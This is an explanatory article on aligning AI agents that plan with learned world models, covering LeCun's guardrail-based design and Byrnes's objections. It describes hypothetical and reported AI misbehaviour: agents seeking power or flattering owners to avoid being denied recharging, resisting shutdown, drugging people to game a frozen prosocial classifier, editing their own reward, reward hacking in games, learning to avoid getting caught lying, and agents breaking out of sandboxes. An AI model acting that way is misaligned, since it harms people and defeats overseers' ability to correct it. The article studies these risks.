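# Alignment research for AI agents that plan with learned world models

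## What world models are and how agents plan with them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. For example, a robot arm's world model might predict where a block will end up if the arm pushes it from the left. A model-based agent uses a world model to choose its actions or to learn how to choose them. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intended. Most recent alignment work concerns large language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. Agents that plan with an explicit world model are built differently. Separate parts of the system can handle the goal, the knowledge of the world and the choice of action, which changes where an alignment failure can start.

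The idea predates machine learning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry models of the world in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. According to *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), control engineers used predictive models in the 1960s and 1970s. These were mostly equations or simulators built by hand. Later, Richard Sutton's Dyna (1990) combined a model learned from experience with planning and acting in one loop. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained one neural network to compress each frame of a game, a second to predict the next compressed frame, and a small controller to act on the result.

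### A definition and its edges

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, write a world model as a mapping:

T : S × A → Π(S)

Here S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, and Π(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Given a state and an action, the model assigns a probability to each possible next state. For a push to the right, it might assign 90% to the block moving two centimetres right and 10% to the block tipping over.

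An agent seldom observes the whole state. For example, a cereal box may hide a cup from its camera. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a world model in terms of a latent state, a compressed internal description that the model computes from the observations and actions so far. From the latent state and a proposed action, the model predicts the next latent state. Depending on the design, it may also predict the next observation, the reward, a safety cost, or whether the episode has ended. The latent state is not guaranteed to match the physical situation. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For instance, a tidying robot rewarded in training only for clearing plates could compute the same latent state whether or not a toddler is in the kitchen.

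Applying the model once predicts the state one step ahead. Repeating this, each time with the last predicted state and a new action, produces a sequence of predicted future states called a rollout.

A world model differs from a policy, which maps a state to an action and need not predict anything. It also differs from a critic (or value function), which estimates the total future reward or cost from a state without predicting the states that follow. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang et al.) counts a large generative model as a world model only if it predicts the consequences of actions and those predictions contribute to decisions.

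Many researchers use the term more loosely. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team find no consensus on what a world model is. They define it as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources, and their definition does not mention actions. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models by output into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict state transitions and planners that propose actions. The narrower sense, in which the model takes actions as input, is the useful one for safety questions, because a planner needs such a model to compare actions.

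### What the four families predict

Latent state-space models are the oldest of the modern families. Dreamer, the best-known series, encodes what the agent sees into a compact state and learns to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Part of the state evolves deterministically and part is random, so the model can represent an uncertain future. According to Wang, Deng and colleagues, the third version trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning. Another team ran Dreamer on a physical robot. Prediction in a small latent space takes little compute, but nobody can see directly what information the state has kept or dropped.

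MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is the standard example of a value-equivalent model. It learns to predict transitions between internal states, along with a reward, a value and a policy. These are all a tree search needs, so the model never reconstructs the board or the screen. The information it keeps therefore depends on the task. Training does not push the latent state to keep facts that have no bearing on reward, even those a safety engineer would badly want.

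A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the latent state of what comes next rather than its raw appearance. Yann LeCun, who introduced the design in 2022, argues that predicting every pixel wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a small JEPA of the same name. An encoder turns a video frame into a latent state z. A predictor takes z and an action and returns ẑ, its prediction of the next frame's latent state. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z′‖², the squared distance between ẑ and z′, the encoding of the actual next frame.

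That loss alone has a degenerate solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every frame to the same point, making prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, Maes and colleagues add a second term that pushes the encodings to spread out in a Gaussian distribution. The term projects them onto 1,024 random directions and penalises any projection whose distribution departs from a Gaussian. The training data are recordings of frames and actions, with no rewards or task labels, so the model learns how things move but does not learn a goal.

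Meta's V-JEPA 2 belongs to the same family. It learns from video by predicting the latent states of masked patches, and an action-conditioned version builds on its pretrained encoder.

Video-generative simulators predict the future as video that a person can watch. According to NeurIPS's abstract for *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an explorable world at 720p and 24 frames per second and responds to the user's actions in real time. People can inspect video directly, unlike a latent state, but convincing video can still contain wrong physics. Wang, Deng and colleagues write that current generative models sample visual patterns rather than solve physical equations. The symptoms they list are objects that appear or vanish without cause, geometry that drifts, and identical actions that produce different visible results.

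Research is spread unevenly across the families. Of the 163 implementation papers that Wang, Deng and colleagues sorted, 100 generate predictions by autoregression or diffusion, the usual methods of video models. Another 29 use latent dynamics, and only five are JEPA models. The selection rules favoured systems that generate futures and excluded pure representation learning, so the JEPA count probably understates interest in that approach. The families also overlap, and a single system may combine a latent transition, a video decoder and a policy.

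### Three uses

The same world model can serve different purposes. In run-time planning, a planner (a search procedure that compares rollouts) queries the model before each decision and selects the actions with the best predicted score. The score comes from a function called the objective. Engineers call it a reward function when the system maximises it and a cost function when the system minimises it.

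Dreamer instead trains a policy and a critic on imagined rollouts, so most of the trial and error happens inside the world model. After training, the policy acts without the world model, but it may keep biases it learned from the model's mistakes.

The remaining use is to evaluate another system. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* describes how DeepMind tests SIMA, an agent that carries out tasks in virtual environments, inside worlds that Genie 3 generates. Genie 3 only simulates what follows from SIMA's actions. It "is not aware of the agent's goal", according to Google, as quoted in TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. The value of such a test depends on whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover the ones the system will meet.

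### One cycle of planning

Model-predictive control is a standard method for planning at run time. The planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, finds the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, executes only the first part of it, and plans again from a new observation. In general, the cost is a sum over the steps of the predicted path. LeWorldModel uses a simpler cost, the squared distance between the latent state the model predicts at the end of the plan and a goal state. The encoder produces the goal state from a user-supplied image of the finished task.

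Suppose a robot arm has to push a block across a table, and the latent state is just two numbers that happen to match the block's position in centimetres. (Real latent states have many more numbers, and they come without labels.) The block starts at (0, 0) and the goal image encodes to (4, 3). The arm can push the block right, push it up or hold still, and the model predicts that each push moves the block 2 cm. The planner looks three actions ahead.

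The encoder first turns the camera image into the present state, (0, 0). The planner proposes candidate plans, and the world model rolls each of them forward:

| Plan | Actions | Predicted end | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right, right, right | (6, 0) | 2² + 3² = 13 |
| B | right, right, up | (4, 2) | 0² + 1² = 1 |
| C | up, up, right | (2, 4) | 2² + 1² = 5 |

A real planner compares more than three plans. LeWorldModel's planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many plans, keeps the best, samples new ones near those, and repeats.

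Plan B has the lowest cost, so the arm carries out its first action, a push to the right. The model predicted that the block would stop at (2, 0). But the tabletop is slicker from left to right than any surface in the training data, and the next camera image shows the block at (4, 0). The model now predicts that the rest of plan B, "right, up", would end at (6, 2), with a cost of 5. The planner discards it and searches again from (4, 0). It finds "up, hold, hold", with a predicted end of (4, 2) and a cost of 1, and the arm pushes up.

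Replanning corrected for a large prediction error here. It would not have helped if a glass had stood at (3, 0), because the block would have hit it before the second image arrived. The choice of horizon is a compromise, because errors accumulate over long rollouts as each prediction feeds the next, but short rollouts miss delayed consequences. TD-MPC2, a control system that plans with a latent model, reduces this problem by adding a critic's estimate of the rewards that come after the rollout ends.

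A planner that searches for the plan with the best predicted score will tend to pick plans that the model scores too favorably, a failure known as model exploitation.

### Where the goal, the knowledge and the choice sit

In the block example, the world model encodes how blocks move, the cost function encodes the goal, and the search chooses the actions. Maes and colleagues make this distinction in *stable-worldmodel*, writing that "a world model is not itself a policy". An engineer can identify each part, and can reuse the same world model for a different purpose by changing the goal image.

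A language model has no such separate parts. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) draws the popular contrast that language models predict the next word, while world models predict how space, time and physical forces will evolve. The difference that matters for alignment is how each system comes to act. Next-token prediction on human text is a form of imitative learning, in which a system learns to predict what people did and then does it. Developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's attempts at tasks and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In ordinary use the model runs without that reward function, and whatever goals it has are somewhere in the weights, mixed in with everything it knows.

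| Design | Objective | Knowledge of the world | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning at run time | A cost or reward function, evaluated at every decision | The world model | A search over rollouts |
| Policy trained on imagined rollouts | A reward function, used only in training | The world model during training, then whatever the policy retained | The policy network |
| Language model with reinforcement learning | A prediction loss and then a reward function, used only in training | The network's weights | The same weights, one token at a time |

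A policy trained on imagined rollouts acts from its trained weights without consulting an objective, so in this respect it is more like a language model than a planner. Safety arguments that rely on people being able to read and edit the objective apply to agents that plan at run time, but they do not automatically apply to Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined rollouts, even though Dreamer is also a model-based agent.

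Even a run-time planner's objective is harder to interpret than it looks. LeWorldModel's objective is one line of algebra, but it measures distance in a learned latent space. If the encoder doesn't represent a glass on the table, the objective scores a plan that breaks the glass no worse than one that leaves it intact.

Two failures known from other AI systems can also occur in these agents. Reward hacking means scoring well on the written objective in a way its designer did not intend. It can arise in every design in the table, since each has a written objective somewhere. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that fits the training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. It requires a learned component that carries the goal, such as a policy, a critic or a language model's weights. A planner with a hand-written cost function and no critic is much less exposed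 to it, though a learned encoder leaves some risk.

Real systems mix the designs. MuZero learns a policy and a value function alongside the model it uses for search. A language model that writes out several options and compares them before acting is also planning in a loose sense, using knowledge it learned from text. Genie 4 pairs Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, with a world model that generates video. Gemini breaks a complex request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie generates it, and revises the steps if the user intervenes. In a robotics demonstration on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, a Gemini model writes a multi-step plan and passes each step as a text caption to the world model, which renders the result.

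Alignment researchers often discuss a hypothetical AI that would plan at run time, though much of what steered its planning would be learned. One of them, Steven Byrnes, uses the term "brain-like AGI" for a general AI that works like the human brain, which he takes to be an actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learner. Such a system would have a world model, an actor that proposes what to think or do, and a critic that learns from reward to judge the proposals.

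### World models in late 2026

World models have improved quickly as simulators, while the published JEPA planners remain small. Genie 2 could sustain an environment for up to 20 seconds, and Genie 3 for several minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October 2026, with sound, speaking characters and more realistic movement. Gangwar reports that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, and Google DeepMind puts continuous interaction at "a few minutes". Eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it by 18 November, according to *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026). DeepMind says its limits include drifting detail, objects that do not reliably persist, and trouble with several agents interacting. LeWorldModel, a JEPA planner, has 15 million parameters, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours, and plans up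 to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders. However, it was tested on simulated tasks such as pushing a block or moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues warn in *stable-worldmodel* that benchmarks of this sort often stay close to the training data, so a high score may reflect correlations in the data rather than an accurate model of the dynamics.

### Four levels of evidence

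A claim that a world-model system is safe can rest on very different observations. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues sort these observations into four levels, and the example of the block on the slick table shows how the levels diverge.

Model-level evidence is about whether the model's predictions are accurate and whether its uncertainty estimates match its real error rate. The block-pushing model does badly on this evidence because it predicted that the block would go to (2, 0), and the block went to (4, 0).

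Planning-level evidence concerns what a planner or learner does with the predictions. On the slick table, a push to the right actually moves the block by 4. Carried out in full, plan B would have ended at (8, 2) with a cost of 17, and plan C at (4, 4) with a cost of 1. The prediction error reversed the ranking of the plans. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes a safety-relevant decision, for instance by altering which plan looks safest or which looks feasible. Many prediction errors don't change such decisions, and average accuracy does not distinguish them from errors that do.

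Behaviour-level evidence covers what happens when the system acts, such as collisions, near misses, broken rules and completed tasks. By this measure the block run succeeded, because replanning brought the block to within a centimetre of the goal. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have found nothing wrong with the model or the plan.

Operational-level evidence concerns sustained use under changing conditions, so one good run on one table provides none of it. This evidence covers how long a fault goes unnoticed, how often somebody has to intervene, whether an update makes the system worse, and whether operators can roll the update back.

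Success at one level does not establish success at another. Better-calibrated predictions support safer planning but do not prove that the planning is safer, and a benchmark run with no collisions does not prove that the model represents every relevant hazard. A runtime shield, which blocks dangerous commands before they reach the motors, can keep behaviour within bounds even when the model is faulty. For each study, Wang and colleagues record the operating conditions, what the method changed, how the researchers measured the change, and the deepest level at which the researchers demonstrated an effect. Wang and colleagues mark a claim as incomplete if any of these is missing.

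## LeCun's argument for safety by design and the objection to it

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued for years that an agent planning with a world model would be safer than a language model. He says people could control such an agent because it can do nothing except minimise the cost functions they give it. In 2023 Steven Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write those functions. The two agree on much of the architecture, and their dispute is mostly about the module that computes the costs.

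### The 2022 architecture

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, presents a vision for an agent he had not yet built. It has six modules:

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from the sensors |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states |
| Actor | Proposes action sequences and searches for the cheapest |
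| Cost | Scores present and predicted states |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and the costs that went with them |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand |

The cost module gives each state s a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and training never changes. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms, such as IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …, and the configurator sets the weights so the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

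LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could include terms that penalise overloaded joints, dangerous heat and a low battery, the equivalents of pain and hunger. Other terms could reward curiosity, human company and praise, or make human pain unpleasant to the agent. He insists that neither learning nor outside modification may alter the intrinsic cost, because otherwise the agent could drift towards bad behaviour.

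The critic learns from memory which situations tend to end in discomfort. It retrieves an old state s_τ and the intrinsic cost recorded δ steps later, then adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error ‖IC(s_τ+δ) − TC(s_τ)‖².

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2. In Mode-2, it runs the planning cycle of model-predictive control, summing the cost over the predicted path. In Mode-1, a policy network acts without using the world model or the cost. LeCun proposes training this policy to imitate the plans that Mode-2 finds, so that skills that once required deliberation become automatic. This matters for his safety claim because a Mode-1 action respects the costs only to the extent that the policy has learned to imitate plans that respect them.

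### Guardrails as terms in the cost

In the 2022 paper, LeCun mentions safety guardrails in passing and warns that a configurator with too much freedom over the intrinsic cost could make the agent's drives hard to control. Guardrails are much more prominent in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at the University of Washington. There he divides the objective into a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which are immutable and ensure safety. The planner applies the guardrails to every predicted state along the path.

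The block-pushing robot's original cost depended only on where the block ended up, so plan B (right, right, up) and a new plan D (up, right, right), which both end at (4, 2), each cost 1. If a glass stands at (3, 0) and a guardrail adds 10 for each predicted state within 1.5 cm of it, plan B's cost rises to 21 because the plan passes through (2, 0) and (4, 0). Plan D never comes that close to the glass, so it still costs 1. The planner therefore chooses plan D, without needing to be trained on examples of broken glasses.

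The same example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose an obstacle at (2, 2) rules out plan D. The best plan that avoids the glass is then C, at a cost of 5, and the planner chooses it over B only if the guardrail adds more than 2 per state. Because the guardrail is one term in a sum, other terms can outweigh it. A hard constraint would exclude plan B regardless of the other costs, and LeCun describes guardrails in both ways. A guardrail also cannot protect a glass that the encoder fails to represent.

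In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. LeCun answered that this was a simplified version of his own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, with many simple ones beneath them. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* includes one of the simple ones, that a robot should not swing its arm around near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. An engineer could start to implement the knife rule by measuring arm speed and distance to the nearest person. Empathy is much harder because there is no agreed quantity to measure.

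### The contrast with language models

In his slides, LeCun describes the goal as systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers fine-tune a language model on examples and human ratings until it mostly avoids bad answers. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun objects that fine-tuning covers common questions but misses the long tail of prompts absent from training.

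The slides also include a formula for how errors accumulate. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. But the formula applies only if every error is permanent, so it does not apply to a model that checks its work and goes back to fix mistakes.

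In February 2026 LeCun restated the case in a reply to Yoshua Bengio, a fellow 2018 laureate, who favours AI that predicts without goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces the reply. LeCun agrees with Bengio that language models are intrinsically unsafe, but he blames their lack of objectives, saying that they merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He argues that an objective-driven system must, "by construction", fulfil its goal and obey its guardrails. His description of language models leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers now add.

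LeCun has since sounded less severe about fine-tuning. The slides claimed that language models cannot be made factual or non-toxic, but in Seoul on 12 October 2026 he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers, according to a Korean article (Park, 2026).

### AMI Labs and the rogue agents of 2026

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company set up to build world models. Its seed funding was reportedly $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" as one of four properties it wants in its systems, along with understanding the real world, persistent memory and the ability to reason and plan. It intends its agents to plan action sequences "subject to safety guardrails", and the uses it names include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare.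 This statement of aims doesn't describe how engineers would write or test a guardrail.

LeCun told Fortune that he isn't worried "at all" about the risk of human extinction. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, also asked him about that year's incidents with rogue AI agents. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

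If that diagnosis is right, it offers little support for objective-driven design. LeCun's architecture promises an agent that does exactly what it was asked, so guardrails that someone had thought to write would have to stop the harm. The diagnosis also raises a problem for his claim, in his 2024 slides, that alignment will be solved through trial and error in sandboxed systems.

### Byrnes's objection: drives that favour power

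In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the agent would minimise its costs and asks what would follow from the cost terms LeCun lists. His argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing anyone from changing their goals.

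A robot might have a hunger cost that rises as its battery drains. A capable world model will predict that people might someday decline to recharge the robot. Over a long enough horizon, plans that secure the robot's own access to power will then score better than plans that depend on permission. The robot might flatter its owners into recharging it, or arrange things so that it doesn't need to ask. A pain cost creates the same kind of incentive, since people might hurt the robot or fail to protect it. So does a curiosity term, since people might not give the robot anything new to do.

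In his slides, LeCun dismisses robot takeover as a projection of human nature onto machines, arguing that intelligence does not correlate with a desire to dominate. That doesn't answer the objection, which applies even to an agent without that desire, as long as it has a battery gauge and good foresight.

Byrnes doubts that deleting the three terms would solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn at all. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes curiosity as taking actions whose outcomes the system cannot yet predict with confidence. A guardrail that relies on predictions is least trustworthy for those same actions. Useful goals also recreate the problem, because an agent built to design a better solar cell would still benefit from resources and from not being switched off.

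Byrnes also argues that treating the machines well would not reliably make them treat people well. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, he says, because they also have built-in motives towards kindness and fairness. Sociopaths feel hunger too but lack those motives, and being kind to them does not reliably make them kind in return. The agent would need a cost term that makes human welfare matter for its own sake, and according to Byrnes nobody has written one.

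### The frozen classifier

LeCun describes this term in a few phrases about taking pleasure in people's joy and finding their pain unpleasant, so Byrnes says he had to guess at an implementation. In his version, engineers record video from a robot as it moves about at random. They pay people to rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether people nearby feel joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. They combine the ratings into one score, a weighted average in which pain counts negatively. They then train a neural network to predict that score for any frame, freeze its weights, and install this "Prosociality Score Model" in the intrinsic cost, where a high score means a low cost.

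This example uses made-up ratings and a simplified score, the sum of the first four ratings minus the fifth. A pleasant afternoon with a family might rate 8, 7, 9 and 3, with 1 for pain, for a total of 26. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds on a drip of morphine and heroin, until in their delirium they thank it for keeping the drip running. That scene rates 10 on each of the first four questions and 1 for pain, for a total of 39, the highest possible score. The classifier's ratings are correct, but the five questions fail to capture what their authors cared about.

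Better questions would still leave the problem of generalisation, because the network learned from ordinary footage and its scores for scenes unlike that footage could be almost anything. Byrnes imagines a robot that gets good scores from watching films of happy people. It begins to edit its own films and discovers that a certain texture effect scores far higher than any real person. It then comes into conflict with people when they try to turn the film off. Freezing the weights stops the robot from tampering with the classifier, but it also preserves every error in the classifier, and the planner can search for those errors.

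The critic also has to generalise, because it learned to predict intrinsic cost from situations the agent had experienced or imagined and must now score plans unlike any of them. Suppose it is accurate to within 1 unit on 9,999 of 10,000 candidate plans, but underestimates the cost of the remaining plan, a disastrous one, by 50 units. Its average error is small, but if the good plans differ by only a few units, a planner that searches all 10,000 will choose the disastrous one every time. This is model exploitation in which the planner exploits the critic's error. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising plans that look unfamiliar, but the obvious versions would also stop the agent from inventing or learning anything new.

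A commenter on the post pointed out that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input, not video frames. Byrnes conceded that this might ease the classifier's generalisation problem but saw no reason it would disappear. Using latent states also makes labelling harder, because people would have to rate internal descriptions they cannot read. The latent states also shift as the encoder keeps learning, while the intrinsic cost stays fixed. In the block example, if retraining swapped the two coordinates, a frozen guardrail would keep protecting (3, 0) even though the encoder now represented the glass's position as (0, 3).

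### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov's answer keeps LeCun's architecture and adds supervision inside it. He works with the hierarchical version, H-JEPA, in which higher levels predict further ahead in more abstract terms and set subgoals for the levels below. In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Leventov (2023) proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much of each plan's score comes from prosocial terms and how much from instrumental ones, such as power and resources. Instrumental terms should dominate when a robot works out how to open a cupboard, but usually not when it plans its day. If they do dominate the plan for the day, the controller would send the decision to a higher level or have the configurator reset the actor.

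This could catch a robot that plans its day around its battery. It would miss the plan to drug the ward, because nearly all of that plan's score comes from the prosocial terms. The controller relies on the same classifier whose errors are the problem.

Leventov also suggests adding components to the critic that check whether a plan meets human standards of ethics, science and reasoning. He admits that people disagree about those standards, that he isn't sure a network could learn them, and that the result would not be provably safe. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion counted, he would have no idea what code to write. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Leventov proposes slowing the learning down to deal with the shifting latent states. The upper levels of the world model would change little over any five-year period, so that the cost functions, the monitoring tools and people's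 understanding could keep up. That would give up much of the adaptability that LeCun wants from a world model.

### Vendrov's comparison with cars

Ivan Vendrov's *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, written soon after LeCun's paper appeared, notes that LeCun specifies neither the guardrail terms nor how the configurator learns to adjust them. Vendrov expects safety work on such an agent to resemble work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each component in isolation, but the danger comes from how the components interact with one another and with widely varied surroundings, so safety requires continual testing and redundancy. On this view, the outcome depends mostly on the precautions taken by whoever deploys the agent.

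LeCun makes a similar argument with his favourite comparison, the turbojet. He says in his slides that there are endless ways to build an unreliable turbojet, but that safe ones exist and came from years of careful engineering. This is a reasonable argument for patience, but it describes safety by testing and revision, which is a weaker claim than safety by construction.

Byrnes, commenting on Vendrov's post, disagreed about where to intervene. He thinks the most important factor by far is whether the agent is trying to bring about a catastrophe. The car comparison is weakest on this point. A car's planner searches only a few seconds of driving and a small set of manoeuvres. A general planner with a long horizon could find and use a gap in its own safeguards, including one no tester had thought of.

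### What arguments about an unbuilt agent can settle

LeCun's claim of control by construction holds within narrow limits. If the agent is in its planning mode and its search succeeds, it will carry out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. This would be equally true of an agent with a terrible cost function. The architecture ties the agent's actions to its objective, but it doesn't guarantee that the objective is good or that the predictions are correct.

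Byrnes needs only one plausible failure to show that the paper's ingredients do not guarantee a safe agent, and the frozen classifier provides one. This one example cannot show that every possible cost function fails, and Byrnes does not claim that it does. He thinks human kindness is decent evidence that a solution exists, and he works full-time on finding one. He also claims that such an agent would probably seek power, but this is a forecast about systems far more capable than today's JEPA planners. LeWorldModel, which pushes simulated blocks, has no representation of an owner who might decline to recharge it, so experiments on systems of that kind could neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

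The disagreement with practical consequences is about the order of work. A defender of LeCun could say that every module in a vision paper is only sketched, and that the cost module will get its details in time like the rest. Byrnes answers that if someone proposed to engineer a new intelligent species and gave only a few sentences to whether it would care about people, nobody would treat that as a detail to fill in later. If the world model, the actor and the planner are all developed first, perhaps as open-source code, anyone could build a capable agent before anyone knew how to make it kind. LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for engineers to fix problems as they appear. In his 2024 slides, written after Byrnes's post, he lists learning the cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems to solve, but he also concludes that guardrail objectives can make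 these systems "safe by construction".

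## The reward-function agenda for brain-like AI

Byrnes's objection to LeCun's cost module comes from a longer project. He expects researchers to eventually work out how the human brain learns and plans, and to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the same principles. The source code of such an AI would have a slot for a reward function, and he wants to know what engineers should write in it. Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at Astera, has two plans for this reward function, but he has serious doubts about both.

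### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes treats the brain as two interacting systems, a view that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes for a general audience. The learning subsystem, centred on the cortex, builds the world model and makes the plans. It starts out like a neural network with random weights and learns during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and supplies reward through dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

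The reward function trains a critic, which chooses among plans. When a person thinks of walking to a sweet shop, the critic scores the idea by how rewarding similar things have been. If the score is high enough, the person goes. Eating the sweets then produces actual reward, which updates the critic.

In January 2026 Byrnes published *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announced a revised edition of his introductory series. One addition defends his claim that even the desire for friendship or justice comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. He writes that if engineers set MuZero's reward to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and aggression. This evidence makes the claim plausible for people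 but does not prove it. Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker would probably reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

If this picture is right, a few lines of code in the reward function have an enormous effect on what the AI ends up wanting. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns board games by playing against itself. It becomes superhuman at winning Othello if the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superhuman at losing if the signs are swapped.

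A better world model would not compensate for a bad reward function. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent without social drives that watches a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. The agent learns that people who queue get ice cream, but this does not make it want ice cream or feel that pushing in would be rude. More observation would make it better at predicting and manipulating Ahmed without making it care about him.

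The reward function doesn't fully determine what the agent wants, because the critic has to generalise. Many people refuse an addictive drug that would give them a lot of reward, because their critic judges the plan bad before they try it. This is sensible for the person, but an engineer who had written the reward function would consider it goal misgeneralisation. The same mechanism could lead an AI to edit its own reward function. Byrnes thinks this matters mainly for irreversible actions and for experiences the agent deliberately avoids. In other cases, the agent tries the action and the resulting reward corrects the critic.

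### Imitation or search

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that this kind of AI would be callous unless somebody found a way to prevent it. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He reasons that if an AI founds a company and runs it for years, or invents a new scientific paradigm, something must explain how it found the right actions, because random ones would almost never achieve that. Byrnes says only two explanations work in practice.

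One is imitative learning. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text, and those predictions directly become its output. Nothing similar happens in people. Hearing someone speak does not send commands to the listener's larynx, and people copy those they admire because they want to. A language model's imitation doesn't depend on any such desire, and the model is mostly not ruthless because most of the people it copies aren't.

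The other explanation is what Byrnes calls consequentialism, in which the AI has preferences about the future and searches for actions that satisfy them. Reinforcement learning and planning over a world model both do this, and brain-like AGI would combine them. He calls an agent "ruthless" if it has no concern for whether people live or die except where that affects its goal. A search algorithm is ruthless by default because it considers any means that scores well. The mild thought that it is good for a person to be happy becomes a drive to maximise the probability that the person is happy, and forcibly drugging them is one way to do that.

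Researchers have already seen small versions of this. An agent rewarded for points in the boat-racing game Coast Runners drove its burning boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Another program paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

Byrnes concludes that there are two routes to superintelligence, both dangerous. He argues that if language models keep getting their abilities from imitation, they will never get far enough beyond human data to reach superintelligence, and another kind of AI will overtake them by searching. If somebody does get language models that far, they will do it by making them search. He expects the new kind of AI to come first.

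In July 2026 Byrnes published an FAQ making the narrower claim that reinforcement learning and search are a "terrifying" way to build AGI, though not one guaranteed to be fatal. He compares this to strapping people to a thousand tons of burning fuel for space travel, which people do anyway because they studied what could go wrong. He counts LeCun's AMI Labs among the groups now taking the "terrifying" approach. The FAQ also answers the objection that real agents never maximise their reward perfectly. Byrnes agrees that they don't, but says that agents can be ruthless even if they make mistakes and want many things at once. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips.

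### Why rewarding visible behaviour could teach scheming

Byrnes argues that penalising bad behaviour would fail for almost every reward function in the literature, because almost all of them are what he calls behaviourist, meaning that they depend only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He writes in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that a negative reward for lying looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying.

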